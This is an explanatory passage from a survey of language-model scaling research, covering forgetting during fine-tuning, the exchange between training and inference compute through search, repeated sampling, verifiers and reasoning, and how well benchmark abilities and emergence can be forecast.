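Developers can reduce the damage by changing how they pretrain. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with an optimizer that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model had lost 31% less of its earlier ability than a copy given the usual training.

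In smaller models, higher learning rates during pretraining also reduced the damage, even when they made the pretraining loss worse. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore perform differently after fine-tuning, and a small model that matches a larger one on loss may still be a worse starting point. Roberts and colleagues also found overtrained models harder to fine-tune, but overtraining was still advantageous in their experiments, which used models of up to 901 million parameters.

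## 2021 to 2026: replacing model size with computation at inference

Overtraining uses extra training compute to reduce the compute a model needs at inference. A developer can also do the reverse, training a smaller model and using more compute on each answer. The model can produce many answers for a program to choose from, search through partial solutions, or write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In the first careful measurement, on a board game, researchers could trade training compute for inference compute at a nearly fixed rate. Researchers later found widely different rates for language models, and on some problems extra inference compute does not improve the results.

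### Training and search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, which combines self-play with tree search. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations and runs the network on each position, or node, that it adds to the tree. Searching more nodes takes more compute per move but no further training.

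Jones trained about 200 networks on boards of 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells, always searching 64 nodes per move. On the largest board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes and measured playing strength. With ten times the training compute, a network needed about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. At a fixed strength, search compute per move therefore falls roughly as training compute to the power −1.18, because 10^1.18 is about 15. This trade-off ended when the search was down to a single node.

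Jones had not expected computation spent on training and on search to replace each other so easily, and suggested that they do because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

The exchange rate between training and search was less stable than it first appeared. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) repeated and extended the experiment. In weak play, it took about 40 times as much search to replace a tenfold increase in training. Near perfect play, a 40-fold increase in training replaced only a 13-fold increase in search. Larger networks alone could not reach perfect play, so no exchange was possible at that level. The gains from search were still predictable, and the formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* accurately extrapolated one of Jones's curves.

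### How far each method goes

Villalobos and Atkinson also compared several ways of moving compute between training and inference. For each one they estimated the range over which one kind of compute replaces the other at a rate better than six to one:

| Method | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 16 times | 5 times |
| Tree search in Hex | 40 times | 40 times |
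| Pruning | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Repeated sampling, with few answers checked | 10 times | 28 times |

Pruning removes the parameters closest to zero and retrains the rest, usually over many rounds. Cutting a network to a tenth of its size this way takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

Repeated sampling can replace much more training compute if a program can check every answer with little computation, as with computer code and formal proofs. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that increasing inference compute by a factor of 100,000 to 1 million could then replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. They had low confidence in this estimate because they extrapolated results from the code-writing system AlphaCode over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics benchmark, the gains from sampling levelled off.

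Methods can also interfere with each other. For example, pruning and overtraining both save compute by shrinking the network, so a developer cannot expect the full benefit of each. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining methods could save a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute at most, except on tasks where answers are easy to check.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured what repeated sampling does for language models. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem and calculated coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct:

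| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics word problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Repairs to real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

The best system at the time solved 43% of the software tasks in one attempt. The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks, because Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its final value was right, and a very small model that tries 10,000 times will sometimes guess it. None of the eight Pythia models solved a single competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts.

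For most models and tasks, the negative logarithm of coverage fell as a power of the number of attempts. Within a model family, the curves had nearly the same shape, so a smaller model needed a roughly constant multiple of a larger model's attempts to reach the same coverage.

Whether those extra attempts are worthwhile depends on the task. One answer from Llama 3 70B takes about as much compute as nine answers of the same length from Llama 3 8B. With the same inference compute, the smaller model had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger one was almost always better at competitive programming. Several attempts with a weaker model can also cost less than one with a stronger model. On the software tasks, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of problems with five attempts at each, for a total of $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one attempt at each,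 for $51.

### Where the power law comes from

Suppose that a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt and that its attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected coverage on this problem is therefore:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% with ten attempts, 63% with 100 and 99.996% with 1,000. The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law.

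Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why the average over many problems falls more slowly. A benchmark contains problems with very different values of p. If f(p) describes how common each value is, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is:

unsolved = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp from 0 to 1

For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Most problems that remain unsolved after k attempts thus have a p below roughly 1/k, and the curve depends on how many such problems there are. If f(p) is close to c·p^(b−1) near zero, the integral gives:

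unsolved ≈ c·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The gamma function Γ(b) is a constant, so the result is a power law with exponent b. When the share of unsolved problems is small, it nearly equals the negative logarithm of coverage, which Brown and colleagues plotted. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law only if the benchmark has this heavy tail of very hard problems.

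The following invented example compares two benchmarks on which a model solves 23% of the problems in one attempt. In the first, every problem has the same p. In the second, f(p) is 0.3·p^(−0.7):

| Attempts | Unsolved, equal problems | Unsolved, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | less than a billionth of 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 11% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 6% |

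On about 13% of the problems in the heavy-tailed benchmark, each attempt by the model has less than a one in 1,000 chance of success, which is why so many remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Hutter's theory of learning curves uses a similar sum, with training examples in place of attempts and rare items in place of hard problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed both halves of the explanation with existing data. On each of 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate of the Pythia models fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and the distribution of p had the required tail. They found an exception when they examined attempts to make models answer harmful requests. Every request to one version of Llama 3 8B succeeded within the available number of attempts. Because there was no tail of very hard cases, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

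The exponent b therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems. Removing the hardest problems from a benchmark would change b and could make the power law disappear. If p is exactly zero for a problem, no number of attempts will solve it.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

High coverage is useful only if someone can identify the correct answer. A proof checker can do this reliably, but most tasks have no such tool. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of answers from Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then selected one answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a second network that scores answers), but the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting cannot select a correct answer that appears only once in 1,000 attempts.

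Unit tests run a program on a few inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, but they miss some errors. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined what happens when a model keeps trying until its program passes these tests.

Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability c and wrong but passes the tests with probability w. The first program to pass is then correct with this probability:

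c/(c + w)

This expression does not depend on the number of attempts. If c is 30% and w is 10%, a single attempt gives a correct program 30% of the time. Five attempts raise this to 69%, but even unlimited attempts cannot raise it above 75%. A stronger model that succeeds 80% of the time in one attempt will therefore do better than this model, however many attempts this model makes.

Stroebl and colleagues found this situation in practice. They tested models on two sets of short programming tasks, used the original unit tests to accept or reject programs, and ran much more thorough tests on the accepted ones. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited compute.

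Wrong programs also do harm if someone uses them. Suppose that on a hard problem c is 0.1% and w is 1%. A model that keeps trying will eventually deliver a program, but that program will be wrong 91% of the time. Extra attempts mostly affect hard problems like this one, because the model has already passed the tests on the easy ones. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. For some weak models and high penalties, the best number was zero.

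These limits depend on the quality of the tests, and the experiments used human-written tests for simple tasks. Better tests raise the limits, and proof checkers remove them because they never accept an invalid proof.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

A developer can also use inference compute to guide a model toward a good answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared two ways of doing this on competition mathematics with Google's PaLM 2. In the first, they fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers several times in a row. In the second, they trained a verifier to estimate how likely each step of a solution is to lead to the correct result, then searched for solutions whose steps scored well. They trained the verifier without human labels by having the model complete the solution many times from each step and counting how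 often it succeeded.

They sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model answered correctly in 2,048 attempts. Easy questions benefited most from repeated revision, while hard ones often needed a mixture of revision and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty took as little as a quarter of the compute needed to draw independent answers and keep the one with the best score.

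They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single answer to each question. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total compute for training and use. Let N be the size of the small model, D its training tokens, M the ratio between the two sizes, and U the number of tokens that the large model would generate over its lifetime. If the small model can use x times as many tokens as the large one, equal compute requires:

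6ND + 2N·xU = M·(6ND + 2NU)

x = M + 3(D/U)(M − 1)

The small model's allowance therefore depends on how much people will use it:

| Tokens generated by the large model, U | Tokens the small model can use per answer, x |
|---|---|
| 0.16 × D | 258 times as many |
| 0.79 × D | 63 times as many |
| 22 × D | 16 times as many |

The small model did better on easy and medium questions and some hard ones when use was light, but only on easier questions when use was heavy. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute hardly helped, however much was used, and training a larger model was more effective. Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

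The comparison favored the small model in some ways. The large model got no extra attempts or revisions, although it could have benefited from them too. Both models were trained on the same amount of data, whereas a developer with 14 times the compute would normally increase data as well as size. The team also left out the compute needed to estimate each question's difficulty.

### Long reasoning and reinforcement learning

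A model can also use more compute by writing a chain of thought, in which it works through a problem before answering. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the model can build on intermediate results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in this way. According to OpenAI, the model learned to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one failed.

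OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for thinking about each answer. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Toby Ord pointed out that the horizontal axis is logarithmic. A straight line therefore means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

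The exam results suggest that the training mattered more than the number of samples:

| Method | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 9% | 74% |
| Most common of 64 answers | 13% | 83% |

Voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by only four points, leaving it far below o1's score with a single answer. The table does not separate the effect of o1's training from that of its longer answers, but the two are linked because reinforcement learning taught the model to use the extra tokens. When a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers, o1 scored 93%.

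The gains varied by task. A version of o1 with further training in programming scored 213 points under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reported only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. On some writing tasks, human raters did not prefer o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o. OpenAI later remarked that reasoning does not lower perplexity, so the measure that most scaling laws predict does not reflect these gains.

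Accuracy cannot keep rising in a straight line, because it cannot exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in their ScaleRL study, fitted sigmoid (S-shaped) curves to reinforcement-learning runs. A sigmoid in the logarithm of compute C can have this form:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (H/C)^B)

R is the success rate, R₀ its starting value and A its ceiling. C is compute, H is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a tenth of H brings 9% of the possible gain, H brings 50%, and ten times H brings 91%. Far beyond H, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^−B, a power law like the one for reducible loss. A nearly straight line on a chart such as OpenAI's may therefore be only the middle of a sigmoid. The formula also distinguishes training methods that approach their ceiling faster from those that have a higher ceiling.

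Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently because it takes a great deal of training for a modest gain, and much of that gain comes from longer answers, which use more compute every time the model runs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts part of this argument but calls it overstated. The price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so an answer that is expensive today may soon be cheap. The efficiency of reinforcement learning has also probably improved since o1 and its successor o3. There is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, which weakens both positions.

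Compute for this kind of training could grow very quickly at first because it started as a small part of total compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, its growth must eventually slow to that of training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year.

### More computation for every token

The methods described so far use extra compute to process more tokens. Researchers have also designed models that use more computation on each token without adding parameters, which lets them measure the effect of computation at a fixed model size.

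Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, ran several copies of the input through one model at the same time. Each copy, or stream, starts with its own learned prefix, and a small network combines the predictions. This adds only about 0.2% to the parameters per stream. The team trained models with 0.5 to 4.4 billion parameters and up to eight streams on 42 billion tokens, and fitted this law:

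L = E + (A/(N·(1 + k·ln P)))^α

P is the number of streams, and the constant k was 0.39 for Python code and 0.33 for general text. Eight streams therefore lower the loss as much as multiplying the parameters by 1.8 for code and 1.7 for general text. The streams resemble an ensemble, so the benefit depends on how much their errors differ. The reducible loss would fall as 1/P if the errors were independent and would not fall at all if they were identical.

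This exchange is inefficient in compute, because eight streams take about eight times as many operations as one, but it has advantages in memory and speed. A chip generating text for a single user spends much of its time reading parameters from memory, and it can process all eight streams during each reading. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, using eight streams increased memory use by 22 times less and delay by 6 times less than enlarging the model to reach the same loss. The benefit should be smaller on a server that already keeps its chips busy with many users.

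The gain on programming tests was larger than expected from the loss. The 1.6-billion-parameter model with eight streams scored 39.1%, compared with 39.2% for the 4.4-billion-parameter model with one stream. On general tasks, it only roughly matched a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues proposed that parameters mainly help a model memorize, while computation mainly helps it reason.

Another design sends each token through the same layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained such a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers at the start, a repeatable block of four layers, and two layers at the end, so a token passes through 132 layers when the block runs 32 times. The team varied the number of repetitions at random during training so that users could choose the number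 later. More repetitions improved performance on reasoning tests, up to about the compute of an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. The gains continued through more repetitions on school mathematics problems than on simple science questions.

Using as much compute as a 50-billion-parameter model does not make a model equally good. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference with 116 training runs and an extended version of Chinchilla's formula:

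L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_once counts the parameters that the model uses once per token, N_rec counts those in the repeated block, and r is the number of repetitions. Repeating a block would be as good as adding new layers if φ were 1, and useless if φ were 0. The fit gave 0.46, so a block repeated eight times acts as if it had 2.6 times as many parameters, but uses eight times the compute. A model with 410 million parameters and four repetitions matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

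The value of φ depends on the design. Calculating parameter updates from only the last few repetitions, a common shortcut that Geiping and colleagues also used, lowered it to 0.38. Adding parallel connections between repetitions raised it to 0.65. Other comparisons at equal training compute found that looped models have a higher loss and know fewer facts than ordinary models, but match or beat them on reasoning, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' proposal.

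Repetition also slows a model down, since each pass can start only after the previous one finishes. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that in standard implementations every pass stores its own intermediate results, so memory use grows with the number of passes and can become too high for small devices.

### When the exchange saves compute

Inference has used as much compute as training once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, and popular models reach that point quickly. Villalobos and Atkinson imagined 300 million users who each ask one question a day and receive 1,000 tokens, for a total of 300 billion tokens a day. At that rate, a model the size of GPT-3, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, would reach the break-even point of 10.5 trillion tokens after 35 days. If it reasoned at length, using ten times as many tokens per answer, it would get there in three and a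 half days.

Whether trading training compute for inference compute reduces the total depends on how much the model is used. Suppose a developer applies Jones's exchange rate, cutting training compute to a tenth and making up for it with 15 times the inference compute per answer. This saves 90% of the original training compute but adds 14 times the original inference compute. Total compute falls only if inference would originally have used less than 6.4% as much compute as training, or about 0.2D tokens. The opposite change, to ten times the training compute and a fifteenth of the inference compute, reduces the total only above about 29D tokens. Between those two levels, neither change reduces total compute.

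The same model can therefore be too small for one purpose and too large for another. A company that wants a few very good answers, for example to help with its own research, can spend heavily on inference. A company that runs a free service for hundreds of millions of people has more reason to train the model longer and keep each answer short. Villalobos and Atkinson expected AI companies to do both, which would make the most capable form of a model available only on a small scale.

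### A local exchange rate

If inference and training compute were equivalent, one rate would apply at every scale. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested how the two interact on short programming tasks. They fitted a formula for the coverage Q as a function of training compute C and the number of attempts k:

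log(−log Q) = a + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

If δ were zero, every tenfold cut in training would require the same multiple of attempts. But the benefit of extra attempts grew with training compute, so δ is not zero. For a fixed coverage, the relation between small changes in k and C is:

d(log k)/d(log C) = −(α + δ·log k)/(β + δ·log C)

As a developer reduces training compute (C) and increases the number of attempts (k), each further cut in training requires multiplying the attempts by a larger factor. The formula predicted results for larger training runs and more attempts with an average relative error of about 8%. Brown and colleagues' curves had suggested that this factor was constant within each model family, but they compared the curves by shape, whereas Krajewski and colleagues directly measured how training compute and the number of attempts interact.

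Over a limited range, inference compute still trades for pretraining compute at a roughly predictable rate. Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, draws on work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson to conclude that ten times the inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. Results for more recent reasoning models are similar. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models with a tenth of the training compute needed 14 times as many tokens to score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Smaller models also use less compute per token, so if these models had a third of the parameters, they would need only about five times the inference compute.

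Inference compute can replace part of a model's size on many reasoning tasks, but the amount varies. Even a formula that covers inference, such as that of Caballero and colleagues, needs a new fit for each task. Inference compute replaces size best when the model already has some chance of success and a reliable checker can recognize a correct answer. Harder problems need more of it to replace the same amount of model size, and no amount can substitute for a larger model on a problem the model never solves or a fact it never learned.

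## 2022 to 2026: from predicted loss to predicted abilities

A developer who can forecast a model's loss still does not know whether the model will write working programs or pass an exam. OpenAI tried to forecast both loss and abilities for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, data or compute, but it compares some of the forecasts with the results.

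### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code, none of which was in the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the forecast.

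OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the average of its negative logarithm fell roughly as a power of training compute C:

average of −log(pass rate) = α/C^k

Because the logarithm is infinite for a problem that a model never solves, OpenAI kept only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. It based these predictions on models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

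This was a long extrapolation, but it covered only problems that much smaller models could sometimes solve. It could not predict when a model would first solve a problem that no smaller model had solved.

Some trends also changed direction. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of its outcome. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

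### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues had argued in 2022 that many abilities cannot be forecast from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a chart, performance stays near the level of guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. They listed dozens of examples, including these:

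| Ability | First model to show it | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Benefiting from chain of thought on mathematics word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Answering the MMLU exam questions | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

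Researchers had already misread the last example. When the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this task, its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded with much the same design as GPT-3 but more compute.

These thresholds vary between model families. On 14 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data and differences in design might explain this.

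### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has T tokens and the scoring rule accepts it only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then:

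exact matches = p^T = e^(−T × loss per token)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token, nats | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model improves a great deal between the first two rows, but a chart of exact matches barely shows it. In each of the next two rows, the number of wrong tokens halves and the share of exact matches rises sharply. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.1% success rate has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, which would make it appear to lack the ability entirely.

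Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on arithmetic with four GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a fully correct answer, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they still required a fully correct answer but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer at about the rate the formula predicts, even though the formula wrongly treats errors in neighboring digits as independent.

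Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-bench. More than 92% of them appeared under one of two strict metrics, exact match or the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. That could be simply because many tasks use these metrics, so rescoring the same tasks was a better test. For LaMDA, the jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks just by choosing a strict enough metric.

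### Jumps that remain

An ability can be hard to forecast even when accuracy per token improves smoothly, because the forecaster still has to know how that accuracy will change on the task in question. Wei and colleagues had found that the loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks improved even in small models whose scores were flat, but they could not use it to predict when the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that strict scoring of final answers does not explain why the quality of intermediate reasoning steps should suddenly improve.

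Other jumps persist under smoother metrics. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues found tasks on which models began to improve only after their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether or not the metric was continuous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases of emergence. Within a single training run, researchers have seen sharp transitions in the loss on individual examples and in the network's internal representations.

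Chance is another cause of sudden jumps in ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, depending on whether they had learned to handle longer numbers. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden jump at the first size where the run happened to succeed.

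The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matches with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. No model below a minimum size succeeded, so there was also a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

They found a similar pattern in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format every time. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times, so it is unclear how much luck contributes to the jumps in the largest models.

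### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, whose scores are harder to forecast than the loss even when they do not jump suddenly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. A model usually gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. The score therefore depends on the probabilities of all the options, while the loss depends only on the probability of the true continuation.

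In this invented example, a larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.08, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Loss on the correct option, nats | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| Correct option's share among the four | 50% | 37.5% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

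The large model has learned what kind of answer fits the question, so it assigns a higher probability to a plausible wrong option as well as to the right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. When the score was the correct option's share of the total probability given to the available options, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for only about 40% of the questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

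The Brier score had made the jumps disappear in the 2023 study, but it did not restore the lost predictability. A continuous metric can turn a jump into a smooth curve, but it still depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested fitting scaling laws for those probabilities too.

### Two opposite findings on task scores

Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether scaling laws work for downstream tasks, meaning the tests and uses that come after pretraining. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from the overtraining study by Gadre and colleagues. They found that performance improved in a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on 18 tasks (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated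 widely or showed no trend.

The choice of text used to measure loss could even reverse a comparison between training datasets. Lourie and colleagues took models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, and tested them with a set of questions about conversations. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code.

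Whether a study found a clear trend also depended on its setup. On a set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used a different model design and number of answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, probably only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

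Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reported in December 2025 that accuracy is predictable after all. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. They skipped the loss and fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The formula resembles the one OpenAI used for HumanEval, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score and not the average of the logarithms. It also follows from the exact-match calculation above if the loss per token is a power law with no floor. Suppose that ten times the compute halves −log Q:

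| Compute, relative to start | −log Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.44 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 3.22 | 4% |
| 100 | 1.61 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 82% |

A simple power law can therefore produce a curve that starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Errors averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on simple science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the example above, 6.7 times the compute would raise accuracy from 45% to 64%, so these errors are small compared with the gains being forecast.

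They also tried the usual two-step method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Its errors were about three times as large, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. Some of the irregularity that Lourie and colleagues found may therefore come from using loss as an intermediate step.

The Apple study's design also made prediction easier. All the models in the main experiments used the same training method and data mixture, and the fits excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance, which removed the region where emergent abilities first appear. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledged that extrapolation became reliable only above a compute threshold that varied by task. When they trained on C4 alone, eight of the twelve benchmarks still followed the formula, but performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance. They also extrapolated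 over a much shorter range than OpenAI did.

Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves but did not measure the size of forecast errors, and an irregular curve might still allow a rough prediction. The two results are compatible if accuracy is predictable for a fixed training method on tasks that the smaller models can already partly do. Neither study shows that anyone can predict when an ability will first appear.

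*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is the search for a single formula. It describes a neural network, trained on the records of openly available models, that forecasts a model's accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic (S-shaped) formula, and it worked on model families that were not in its training data. This supports the view that many irregular curves contain usable patterns. However, the method relies on past accuracy, which probably helps little while a model still scores at chance.

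### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

If a model's abilities depended only on its loss, they would be the same whether a developer reached that loss with a larger model or with more data. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues tested this with OPT, a family of models from Meta. They evaluated copies of six models, saved throughout training, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. The models had 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and each prompt contained two solved examples.

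The curves of average accuracy against perplexity largely overlapped for the different model sizes. A small model and a large one at the same perplexity did about equally well, even though the large one had reached that perplexity after fewer tokens. The curves separated when accuracy was plotted against compute or the number of training tokens.

Xia and colleagues also looked at tasks with sudden jumps in accuracy. On these tasks, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1 nats. Before that, the probabilities of right and wrong options had both been rising, and accuracy improved only when they began to diverge. Schaeffer and colleagues later identified this pattern as the obstacle to forecasting multiple-choice scores. When accuracy was measured at many points during training, though, the jumps became fairly smooth curves.

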